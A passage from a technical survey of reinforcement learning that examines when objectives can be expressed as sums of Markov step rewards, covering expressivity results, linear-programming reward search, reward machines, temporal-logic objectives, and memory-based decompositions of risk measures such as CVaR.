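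A designer who wants variety within each run can instead score each trajectory by the entropy of its own visits. This is a trajectory objective, but it needs a count of visits to each state. The coin toss scores 0 because each run still stays in one room.

### Variance of the total

The variance of the step values within one trajectory is a trajectory score, but the variance of the total return across trajectories is not, because it can't be computed from a single trajectory.

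The objective "mean of the total minus 3 times its variance" violates independence. It scores a guaranteed total of 1 at 1 and a guaranteed total of 0 at 0, so it ranks the first higher. If each is mixed evenly with a guaranteed 0, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, and scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The second is unchanged and still scores 0, so mixing both options with the same outcome has reversed their order.

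Bowling and colleagues diagnose the problem differently. In their example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the variance penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received. With a penalty of 3, this strategy always gives a total of 1 and so scores 1, while always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. An agent that does not remember the first reward can't follow this strategy. They conclude that the objective violates their temporal axiom, and that enlarging the state solves the problem.

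Their example violates both the temporal axiom and independence. A larger state helps with the first violation, but no record of the agent's own past is enough to fix the second. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent chooses between 0 and 1 or receives a fixed total. If the fixed total is 0, the agent should choose 0, since choosing 1 scores −0.25. If the fixed total is 1, it should choose 1, which guarantees a total of 1. When the agent chooses, its history is the same in both cases, but the right choice depends on what it would have received if the coin had landed the other way.

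A separate reward for each of these two environments could make the right choice optimal, but it would still misrank other policies. With a fixed total of 0, choosing 1 with probability ⅔ gives a mean of ⅓ and a variance of 2/9, for a score of −0.33. That is worse than always choosing 0 or always choosing 1, which could not happen if the score were an expectation.

### Tasks as demands on policies

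Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from what a designer wants the agent to do and ask whether some Markov reward would convey it. They distinguish three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. All of them should be optimal, and every other policy should be worse.
- A partial ordering of policies, which can also separate bad policies from terrible ones.
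- A partial ordering of trajectories of a given length, such as "reach the goal safely in fewer than thirty steps".

The analysis covers only deterministic policies in a finite environment with a fixed discount factor. Policies are compared by their expected return from the start state. Orderings matter because "reach the goal quickly" leaves open whether standing still or walking into a fire is worse.

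"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some tasks of each kind it considers have no Markov reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes these four better than all the others. The task can also be stated as a trajectory score that is 1 if all the moves match. The agent then needs to remember only its last direction.

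No reward function can express the objective in either of their two small counterexamples, but the reasons differ. Each example has two states and two actions. In the steady-state case, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second. But an agent that takes action 2 in the first state never reaches the second, so the policy that takes action 2 in both states produces the same trajectories and has the same value under any reward.

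In the entailment case, the agent should take different actions in the two states, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. The proof that this is impossible is shortest if the actions affect only the rewards and not the movement between states. The value of a policy is then $x_i + y_j$, where $x_i$ is the contribution of action $i$ in the first state and $y_j$ that of action $j$ in the second. We have

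$$(x_1 + y_2) + (x_2 + y_1) = (x_1 + y_1) + (x_2 + y_2).$$

If both acceptable policies on the left have the highest possible value, the two on the right must have it too. So the reward also makes taking the same action twice optimal.

Abel and colleagues also study a weaker requirement, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as they are all better than every other policy. This helps if the designer wants to rule out only the policy that takes action 2 in both states. A reward of −1 for action 2 and 0 for action 1 gives the acceptable policies values of 0, −1 and −1, and the unacceptable one −2. If the three acceptable policies had to be equally good, the fourth would be just as good. The weaker requirement does not help when the policy must take different actions in the two states, because by the equation above at least one unacceptable policy is at least as good as the average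 of the acceptable ones.

### Replies to the two counterexamples

Bowling and colleagues object that the steady-state task requires preferring one policy to another even though both produce the same distribution of histories, and their definition of a goal rules out such a preference. Their objection seems right for most purposes. A designer who cares what the agent would do in the second state usually thinks the agent might end up there, and can express this by giving the agent some probability of starting there.

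The entailment task does concern what happens, and Bowling and colleagues find that it violates their temporal axiom, because whether action 1 is good in the second state depends on the action taken in the first. They report that a later paper by Abel and others resolves the case with a simple procedure for constructing a larger state. The task therefore belongs with "exactly once" and "in this order".

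### Finding a reward by linear programming

Abel and colleagues use linear programming to decide whether a Markov reward exists for a given environment and task. Linear programming finds the best values for a set of unknowns under linear constraints. For a policy $\pi$, let $\rho_\pi$ list the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is $\rho_\pi \cdot R$, where $R$ is the list of unknown step values. This value is linear in $R$ because the policies are known.

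For a set of acceptable policies, the method has four steps:

1. List the "fringe", which contains all unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action.
2. Compute $\rho$ for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to be worse by at least $\varepsilon$.
4. Find the step values that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If it is above 0, they express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

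Checking the fringe is enough because changing one action at a time, in a suitable order, can turn any optimal policy into any other without losing value. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, the first unacceptable policy on the way to it from an acceptable optimal policy would also be optimal, and that policy is in the fringe.

In the entailment example, the fringe consists of the two policies that take the same action twice. If the acceptable policies have value $V$, each fringe policy can have value at most $V - \varepsilon$. Adding these two inequalities and using the equation above gives $2V \le 2V - 2\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ can't be positive.

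The method also works for the two kinds of ordering, since the discounted return of a fixed trajectory is linear in the step values there too. The two inequalities for vacuuming and mopping are a small example. The method takes polynomial time in the size of the problem. However, if the rewards may take only a few given values, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

The answer to whether step values can express an objective holds only for the environment tested. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Their method can search for a common reward if the designer can list the environments, but it does not help a designer who doesn't know how the environment works.

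### How often a suitable reward exists

In their first experiment, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies and used the linear program to check whether each set had a Markov reward. The environments had four states and three actions by default. The researchers varied six properties, including the number of states, the discount factor and the randomness of the transitions, and drew 200 sets for each setting.

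In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The weaker requirement was easier to meet than strict equality. Most clearly, sets of very different policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones. This fits the entailment argument, since policies that differ in many states can be recombined in many ways, and every recombination would also have to be optimal. The experiment shows that failures also occur outside contrived cases, but it does not measure how common they are for tasks that people want, because the sets were chosen at random, which is not how people choose acceptable policies.

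In the second experiment, an agent learned to cross a small grid with a goal, a fire and a wall, and slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent moved at right angles to the direction it needed to go and relied on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs, a reward from the linear program quickly led the agent to one of these policies. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. The comparison gives the linear program's reward an advantage, because its designers had to know the acceptable policies to construct it.

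### Ranking all policies or only finding the best

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that expressing an objective through per-step rewards is almost trivial if only the best policy matters. For any stationary policy that does not randomise, a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for deviating makes it optimal. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because in complex environments a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy, and the reward then has to guide its choice among imperfect ones.

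They apply this standard to problems with several rewards, each with its own expected return $J_1, \ldots, J_k$ and the same discount factor. If a single reward reproduces a ranking that depends only on these returns, then a weighted sum of the rewards does too. Each $J_i$ is a linear function of the visits $\rho_\pi$, and so is the expected return under the single reward. Since that return can't change unless one of the $J_i$ does, linearity implies that it is a weighted sum of the $J_i$.

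Except in degenerate cases, this excludes several natural objectives. One is maximising the smallest of the expected returns. If one policy earns (1, 0) and another (0, 1), the smallest return is 0 for both, but a coin toss between them earns (½, ½), whose smallest return is ½. Two others are maximising the number of returns that reach a threshold and maximising one return once another is high enough. A strict order of priority, such as safety first and speed only to break ties, violates continuity because any chance of more safety outweighs any amount of speed, so no mixture balances the two.

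Maximising the smaller of two expected returns can require a stationary policy to randomise, and no ordinary reward can make randomising strictly better. Skalse and Abate suggest instead that no ordinary reward can express this objective because the best action can depend on how much of each reward the agent has already earned. That explanation would be correct for maximising the expected value of the smaller return, which is a trajectory objective. It can't be the reason for the smaller of two expected returns, because Szepesvári proves that for every policy that uses the past, some stationary policy has the same expected discounted visits, and therefore the same expected returns.

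### Attitudes to risk under a constant discount

Skalse and Abate ask whether one can express an attitude to risk by replacing a reward with another whose return is, for example, the logarithm of the original return. They prove that if two rewards with the same discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all trajectories alike, one return is a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. This result rules out logarithmic, quadratic and exponential utilities.

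This does not contradict the earlier recursion for the exponential utility, because the multiplier $e^{\lambda r}$ in that recursion depends on the transition, whereas Skalse and Abate keep the discount constant.

They are unsure whether their proof needs the lower limit of 0.5 on the discount factor, but some lower limit is necessary. With a discount factor of 0.1, a reward with possible step values of 0, 1 and 2 ranks all trajectories the same way as one with values of 0, 1 and 3, because the first step on which two trajectories differ decides which is better. But repeating one step value forever gives returns of 0, 1.11 and 2.22 under the first reward and 0, 1.11 and 3.33 under the second, and multiplying by one constant and adding another cannot turn the first set of returns into the second.

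The theorem also assumes that every sequence of states and actions is possible. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way, the state determines the whole past, so a reward can reproduce any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate think this is of little use, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to another environment.

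### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it concerns what is possible as well as what happens. An example is the instruction "You should always be able to return to the start", which the agent can obey without ever returning. Suppose a robot goes through a door and stays in the next room. It has obeyed the instruction if the door opens from both sides, but not if the door has locked behind it. The trajectory is the same in both cases, so any score based only on the trajectory must be the same too.

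In a single known building, a designer can list the rooms an agent can't return from and penalise entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has such a reward for each environment, but that no ordinary reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They argue that listing the states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, because it is meant to work in unknown environments. Modal instructions may still be useful. An agent that learned in a simulation to avoid risky states may be safer in the real world than one that learned to avoid only unsafe states, because the simulation may understate the risk.

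### Comparing seventeen ways to state an objective

An objective that step values cannot express needs a more expressive formalism. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms. One formalism can express another if it can produce all of the other's policy rankings in every finite environment. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

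An arbitrary function of a single discounted return is as expressive as an arbitrary score for trajectories. The proof encodes each trajectory in its return, much as the earlier code used the digits of one number, and the function then decodes it. As with that code, the result has little bearing on practice.

Arbitrary functions of several expected returns are as expressive as arbitrary functions of the distribution of trajectories. But this can require a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 400 reward functions for ten states and four actions.

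They also give a simple distribution objective that no trajectory score can express. The objective is for a certain trajectory to occur with a probability of at least 0.5, so probabilities of 0.5 and 1 are equally good, and 0 is worse. But a probability of 0.5 is an even mixture of the other two, so its expected score would be halfway between theirs and therefore lower than the score for 1.

None of the practical options is best overall, because linear temporal logic, the long-run average and reward machines can each express rankings that the other two can't. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens "eventually" or "always", can express some objectives that ordinary rewards can't. But each trajectory either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so in a deterministic environment it can't rank three deterministic policies from best to worst. The long-run average ignores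 early steps. Reward machines, which add a finite memory to the reward, can't express objectives whose value jumps after an arbitrarily small change in the policy.

Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies, so allowing agents to use memory might change some of the results. They also assume a constant discount and do not assess how hard each kind of objective is to optimise. They suspect that the most expressive options are intractable in general, so it is better for a designer to find out which test an objective fails and add only what is needed to address that failure.

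| Objective | Failed test | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge exactly once | Equal remainders | Count recharges up to two |
| Vacuum before mopping | Equal remainders | Remember whether vacuuming has happened |
| Expected maximum | Affine in the remainder | Remember the best value so far |
| Two goals with different discounts | Monotonicity | Add a clock or a weight for each goal |
| Median or semivariance of the step values | Small statistic | Approximate it, or fix the target in advance |
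| Different actions in two states | Linear program finds no margin | Remember the earlier action |
| Limit on an expected cost | Independence, continuity | Use a constrained solver that allows randomising |
| Entropy of visited states | Mixture beats both parts | Optimise the distribution of visits directly |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | Independence | Track the running total and search over one extra number |
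| Smallest of several expected returns | Mixture beats both parts | Optimise the minimum over randomising policies |
| Strict order of priority | Continuity | Optimise the goals in order |
| Behaviour in states the agent never reaches | Same trajectories, different ranks | Give those states some probability |
| Ability to return to the start | Same trajectory, different scores in different environments | Compute step values from a model of the environment |

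## Adding memory so that an objective becomes a sum

Many of the repairs in this table add a record of the past to the state, and they work because of a simple identity. Let $u(h)$ be the score of the history $h$ so far. After every step, pay the agent the amount by which the score has changed. Over a trajectory with histories $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_T$, the payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\,u(h_{t+1}) - u(h_t)\,\big] = u(h_T) - u(h_0),$$

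because each score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting score is the same for every trajectory, so an agent that maximises its expected total payment also maximises the expected score. For the maximum of 2, 5, 1, starting from 0, the payments are 2, 3 and 0, which sum to 5. If step values can be negative, the first payment should be the first step value itself.

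The identity requires an undiscounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of 2, 3 and 0 add up to 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, so the agent would prefer a single step worth 4.8, although its maximum is below 5. Dividing the reward at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$ cancels the discount. The rewards are then 2, 3.33 and 0, and their discounted sum is 5 again. But this requires keeping track of the time step, and after 44 steps it makes the rewards about a hundred times larger. If episodes are finite, leaving out the discount is simpler.

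### Scores for unfinished trajectories

A designer may have a score only for complete trajectories, as in chess. *Utility versus Reward function*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, handles this case by fixing a default policy and scoring each unfinished history by the expected final score if the agent follows that policy from then on. At the end no actions are left, so the expectation equals the actual score and the identity still holds. The choice of default policy changes the per-step rewards but not the ranking of policies. Armstrong concludes that maximising a utility and maximising a reward are equivalent when the number of steps is finite and known.

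The equivalence can fail when a trajectory has no last step. In Armstrong's counterexample, the utility is 1 if an agent chooses action $a$ forever and 0 if it ever chooses $b$. If the default is to choose $b$, the expected utility is 0 after every history, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to keep choosing $a$. Making $a$ the default solves this problem, because the agent then loses 1 when it first chooses $b$. But if the utility is instead 1 for choosing $a$ infinitely often and 0 otherwise, no finite history affects the final score, so any default that ignores the past gives rewards of 0.

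### Decomposition depends on the state

Nägele and colleagues turn the identity into a general method. They add a memory $m_t$ to the environment's state, update it with each new step value, and compute the reward from the memory and the step value alone. The result is an ordinary decision process whose return is the sum of these rewards. They prove that every policy has the same expected return in the new process as in the original one, so the method preserves the ranking of all policies. Any algorithm for ordinary rewards can then be used without modification and keeps its convergence guarantees.

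Their two-step example for the expected minimum shows how memory improves the policy. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. After a 1, the certain 0 lowers the minimum by 1, while the gamble lowers it by 0.3 on average (3 with probability 0.1), so the agent should gamble. After a −1, the agent should take the certain 0, which leaves the minimum unchanged, while the gamble lowers it by 0.1 on average. When the state includes the first reward, the best policy has an expected minimum of −0.15. Always gambling gives −0.2, and never gambling gives −0.5.

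Whether an objective decomposes therefore depends on how the state is described. If the state contains the whole history, every trajectory score decomposes, as Bowling and colleagues also note. The practical question is how much of the history the state has to contain.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient memory

Two histories $h$ and $h'$ can share a memory value if all later payments are the same after both, that is, if

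$$u(h, x) - u(h) = u(h', x) - u(h') \quad \text{for every continuation } x.$$

If the two sides differ for some $x$, at least one reward along $x$ must differ between $h$ and $h'$, so a memory that merges them would give the wrong reward after at least one of them. This resembles the earlier grouping of remainders, except that we group beginnings, because an agent receives its rewards from first to last, and we compare changes in the score instead of the score itself. For a plain sum, all histories belong to one group, so no memory is needed.

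One can usually find the memory in three steps:

1. Write out the change in score when a step worth $r$ follows the history $h$, and list the features of $h$ that appear in it.
2. Check that one can update each feature from the listed features and the new step. If not, add whatever is missing.
3. Remove anything the state already contains, and merge values that lead to the same payments from then on.

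| Objective | Memory | Payment for a step worth r | Payments for 2, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | none | r | 2, 5, 1 |
| Maximum of non-negative values | highest value b so far | max(0, r − b) | 2, 3, 0 |
| Mean | count n, sum s | (s + r)/(n + 1) − s/n, or r at the first step | 2, 1.5, −0.83 |
| Square of the total | total c so far | (c + r)² − c² | 4, 45, 15 |
| Product | product p so far, starting at 1 | pr − p | 1, 8, 0 |
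| At least two steps worth 2 or more | number of such steps, up to two | 1 when the number reaches two, otherwise 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

(Nägele and colleagues give a divisor for the mean that is one too large.) In the earlier example of work and play with different discount factors, the rewards depend only on the activity and the time step, so adding a clock to the state is enough.

Nägele and colleagues also show that $k + 1$ numbers are enough memory when the score depends only on the number of steps and $k$ other quantities. Each quantity must combine the step values, or functions of them, by an operation such as addition, multiplication or the maximum. For the Sharpe ratio, the numbers are the same count, sum and sum of squares as before.

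When an objective is a product of positive factors, adding memory can be unnecessary. A multiplier that depends on the transition already gives the right choices, so the agent needs to track the running product only if the algorithm requires a plain sum.

### Reward machines

When a task consists of a few stages, the memory can be a finite-state machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced this kind of memory, called a reward machine, in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them, and a rule for the reward on each move. A labelling function translates the environment's states into simple facts, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine", which the reward machine takes as input. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* describes reward machines as general enough to cover regular expressions and temporal logic over finite sequences.

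Suppose a robot on a ten-by-ten grid has to fetch coffee and take it to the office. The machine has three states: no coffee, coffee, and delivered. It starts at "no coffee" and moves to "coffee" when the robot enters the cell with the coffee. If the robot then enters the office, the machine moves to "delivered", gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns a reward of 0, including entering the office without coffee.

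The 100 cells and three machine states give 300 combinations. The episode is over in 100 of these, so the robot chooses an action in only 200. The robot can move in four directions, so a table of action values has 800 entries instead of 400.

Consider a cell with the coffee machine three cells to the west and the office two cells to the east. Without coffee, the robot should go west, and the whole task takes eight moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward on the eighth move is worth $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. With coffee, the robot should go east, and the reward on the second move is worth 0.9. If the robot could see only its cell, a fixed rule would have to send it the same way both times. It could still succeed by returning along the neighbouring row, but this would take ten moves. A robot that started in that row could also arrive at the office without coffee.

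The reward depends on the past if we look only at the cell, but it is Markov in the cell and machine state together. As *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes, this lets us use standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience.

The labelling function is often harder to provide than the machine. On a grid it is a list of cells, but a robot with a camera has to recognise coffee. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* trains a classifier for the labels on a fixed set of labelled trajectories. The agent can then compute its own rewards for any new machine that uses the same labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the labelling function. It points out that without suitable labels, a reward machine cannot express some ordinary Markov rewards. If the only labels are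 coffee and office, for example, no machine can reward the robot for standing in one particular empty cell. The designer doesn't always have to write the machine either. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) cites methods for translating logical specifications into machines automatically and for learning machines from an agent's interactions.

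### Logical objectives without a deadline

Linear temporal logic can express tasks with no last step, such as "always avoid the stairs" or "eventually reach the charger". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. From the road, the car can either drive on or visit the station and return.

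Suppose a car must visit a station exactly once. The long-run average of a reward without memory can't express this objective, because a car that visits once and then drives on forever has the same average as a car that never visits. In both cases, the average equals the reward for driving on. A machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. Le and colleagues prove that a finite machine can provide such a reward for every objective in linear temporal logic, even when the transition probabilities are unknown.

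A discounted sum would not work here, because it can rank a fast route to a target above a more reliable one. If reaching the target earns 1, arriving on the $k$-th move is worth $\gamma^{k-1}$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain arrival on the twentieth move is worth 0.14, but a half chance of arriving on the fifth is worth 0.33. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no translation from reaching a target to discounted rewards preserves the best policies in general.

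Even with the right memory, an agent may be unable to learn such an objective reliably. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of samples if and only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether the formula holds. The limit on samples may depend on the size of the environment and the permitted error and chance of failure, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

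Their argument uses two environments with a start, a good state and a bad state. In one environment, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and action 2 to the bad state with probability $p$. In the other, the actions are swapped. In both, the agent otherwise stays at the start and can try again. The goal is to reach the good state eventually, which the right action achieves with certainty and the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen at least one transition away from the start, it can only guess which action is right. To be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, it needs at least

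$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta = 0.1$ this is 161 samples if $p$ is 0.01 and about 16,100 if $p$ is 0.0001. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is always enough.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent has only 100 steps and $p$ is 0.0001, even the right action succeeds only about 1% of the time, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Rare transitions matter only when the agent has unlimited time to wait for them. Yang and colleagues confirmed in experiments with existing algorithms that smaller values of $p$ required more samples.

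Later work gets around the result by changing the algorithm's inputs or its guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives the algorithm an extra input, the recurrence time, which is how long a trajectory must be before, with high probability, it has settled into a set of states it never leaves and visited each of them twice. The algorithm treats actions it has rarely tried as if they led to success, which makes it explore them. It stops once everything its current policy can reach within the recurrence time has been tried often enough. The number of samples is polynomial in the recurrence time and the other quantities.

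One still has to know the recurrence time. Perez and colleagues derive an upper bound for it from the smallest transition probability, but the bound can be enormous. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.1, it is about 600 billion steps.

Palasamudram and colleagues need no such information. Their algorithm works in stages, and at stage $k$ it assumes that the smallest transition probability is $1/2^k$ and aims for an error and a failure probability of $1/2^k$ each. Eventually the guess is low enough, and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards. This doesn't contradict the result by Yang and colleagues, because that stage depends on the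 unknown transition probabilities, so a user cannot tell when the algorithm has reached it.

### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. It depends on the whole distribution of returns, so no trajectory score expresses it. But it becomes an expected trajectory score once we fix a threshold $z$. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, state the formula

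$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z \Big( z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(z - G)_+\big] \Big),$$

where $G$ is the return and $(z - G)_+$ is the shortfall below $z$, or 0 if there is none.

It holds because raising $z$ slightly raises the first term by the same amount and raises the expected shortfall by that amount times the probability that $G$ is below $z$. Since the expected shortfall is divided by $\alpha$ before it is subtracted, the expression increases until a fraction $\alpha$ of the returns lies below $z$. At that point, the expected shortfall divided by $\alpha$ is the average shortfall in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, and subtracting it from $z$ leaves the average return in those cases.

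To find the best policy we maximise over policies as well as over $z$, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter. We can therefore fix $z$, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall, and then choose the best $z$. The shortfall is a function of the total reward, so the necessary memory is the reward $c$ accumulated so far. The payment for a step worth $r$ is the reduction in the shortfall,

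$$(z - c)_+ - (z - c - r)_+.$$

If rewards are not negative, this is simply the reward, capped at the amount still missing.

For example, suppose the first step gives 0 or 5 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The objective is to maximise the average of the worst half of its totals. Let the threshold be $z = 9$. After a 0, the agent is 9 short. The sure 4 leaves a shortfall of 5 and the gamble leaves 4.5 on average, so it should gamble. After a 5, it should take the sure 4, which removes the shortfall. Its totals are then 0 or 10 with probability ¼ each and 9 with probability ½. The expected shortfall is 9/4, so the objective is 9 − 2 × 9/4 = 4.5. If the agent always takes the sure 4, the objective is only 4. No other threshold does better, and for this kind of problem it is enough to try the totals that can occur.

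Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the accumulated reward "stock" and update it by

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}, \qquad c_0 = -z.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ converts the missing amount into the return needed from the next step onwards. If the threshold is 9, the first reward is 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the stock is (5 − 9)/0.9 ≈ −4.44. The agent then needs a return of about 4.44 from the next step onwards, which discounting reduces to the missing 4. Since rescaling a shortfall by a positive factor doesn't change which policy minimises it, the agent can use the same objective at every step without tracking the time.

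The starting stock can also be used to set an agent's goal. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play Pong and used the starting stock to specify which final score to aim for. The agent could reach various specified scores within a range.

### Why some published decompositions are suboptimal

Many researchers considered it impractical to store the accumulated reward, because it can take a continuous range of values. In 2015, Chow and others proposed storing the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1, and several groups built on this method. Hau and colleagues prove that it can miss the best policy, however finely one divides the risk levels.

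The method is correct for a fixed policy. It uses an imagined adversary who shifts weight towards bad outcomes, within limits set by $\alpha$, and the conditional value at risk is the lowest average the adversary can reach. When optimising, the policy should be chosen before the adversary responds, but the published method lets the agent pick its action after seeing the adversary's weights.

To see the effect in the previous example, suppose the adversary puts weight $w$ on the first reward being 0 and $1 - w$ on its being 5, and the agent takes the sure 4 after a 5.

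- If the agent also takes the sure 4 after a 0, its value is $4w + 9(1 - w) = 9 - 5w$. The adversary chooses $w = 1$, for a value of 4.
- If it gambles after a 0, its value is $9 - 9w$ up to $w = ½$ and $4 + w$ beyond that. The adversary chooses $w = ½$, for a value of 4.5.
- If the agent can switch after seeing $w$, it always gets the higher of the two values. The adversary's best choice is where they cross, at $w = 5/6$, for a value of 4.83.

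No policy achieves 4.83. At the crossing point the two actions after a 0 look equally good, so the method may return the policy worth 4 instead of the one worth 4.5.

Hau and colleagues note that people have applied such algorithms to problems like motion planning for automated vehicles, where a suboptimal policy could be dangerous. The error does not affect methods that track the accumulated reward. A risk-level method also works for value at risk, a quantile of the return, and Hau and colleagues give a corrected version of it.

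### Rewards that change during learning

The threshold method also works for the variance, since

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - 3\,\mathrm{Var}(G) = \max_z\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,G - 3(G - z)^2\,\big].$$

The best $z$ is the mean of $G$ over all branches. In the previous section's example, the right choice depended on what the agent would have received if a coin had landed the other way. The agent's past contains no information about that, but $z$ does, because the mean includes the other branch.

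Both objectives are a *maximum* over several expected scores, so one can try each score and keep the best result. The entropy of visited states is a *minimum* instead:

$$-\sum_s d(s) \log d(s) = \min_q \sum_s d(s)\,\big[-\log q(s)\big],$$

where $q$ ranges over all distributions on the states. Each $q$ defines an ordinary reward, $-\log q(s)$ for being in state $s$. The agent has to do well under whichever of these rewards is worst for it, so optimising them one at a time doesn't help.

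Zahavy and colleagues treat convex problems of this kind as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. For the entropy, a natural version sets $q$ to the average visits so far, so rarely visited states get a high reward. In the earlier example, an agent picks one of two rooms and stays there. If each room starts with one imaginary visit and the agent first picks the left room, the shares become ⅔ and ⅓, and the rewards are 0.41 for the left room and 1.10 for the right. The agent then picks the right room, which makes the shares equal. As this continues, each room's share of the visits approaches one half.

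At the end, both rooms have a reward of 0.69, so an agent trained only on that final reward could choose the left room every time. The solution is therefore the whole collection of policies, and the agent picks one at random before each run.

A constraint on an expected reward works similarly. In Szepesvári's example, the expected constrained reward is −0.6 for always moving and 0.2 for always staying, and it must be at least 0. We give the constrained reward a weight, and after each round we raise the weight by the amount of any violation or lower it by the amount of any surplus. Moving raises the weight by 0.6 and staying lowers it by 0.2. The weight therefore stays near the value at which both are equally good, with one round of moving for every three of staying, which matches the correct probability of ¼ for moving.

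### The costs of memory

The table shows how many states an agent must distinguish on a 100-cell grid if it takes 20 steps, each worth a whole number from 0 to 5. It counts only states in which the agent still has a decision to make and leaves out the clock that a fixed deadline may also require.

| Memory | Possible values | States with 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 |
| Coffee machine task | 2 | 200 |
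| Highest value so far | 6 | 600 |
| Time | 20 | 2,000 |
| Accumulated reward | 96 | 9,600 |
| Count and sum | 970 | 97,000 |
| All past step values | about 7 × 10¹⁴ | about 7 × 10¹⁶ |

The amount of data needed does not have to grow as fast as the number of states, because the designer knows how the memory changes and the memory usually has no effect on how the environment behaves. When the robot moves from one cell to the next without coffee, it can also work out what the same move would have done with coffee and learn from both. This reduces the number of real moves the robot needs but not the amount of computation. If the accumulated reward is a real number, the designer also has to round it or use a function that generalises between nearby values.

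Sparse feedback is harder to avoid. A reward equal to the change in score is zero whenever the score stays the same, and a running maximum can stay the same most of the time. Nägele and colleagues observed slow initial learning when they searched for the best state along trajectories of many hundreds of steps. They suggest starting with short trajectories and lengthening them during training.

In the coffee task, the robot gets no reward for the step that changes its memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes such tasks from those in which the reward also covers the steps that advance the memory. If random exploration finds the coffee in one episode out of ten, and then the office in one out of ten of those, the robot gets its first reward after about a hundred episodes. A designer can instead give 0.5 for the coffee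 and 0.5 for the delivery, and subtract the first 0.5 if the episode ends without a delivery. The totals are still 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the robot gets a signal earlier. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* points out that rewards tied to the machine's state don't help if the labelled events are rare, since a robot that never finds the coffee never receives the first 0.5.

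## Learning with a maximum, a minimum or another aggregate

A designer can keep the same rewards but change how the learning algorithm combines them, which can take a single line of code. Whether the agent then learns the best behaviour depends on the aggregate and on whether outcomes are random.

### The Q-learning update for a general aggregator

Q-learning keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimated returns for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the action earns $r$ and leads to $s'$, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a new estimate:

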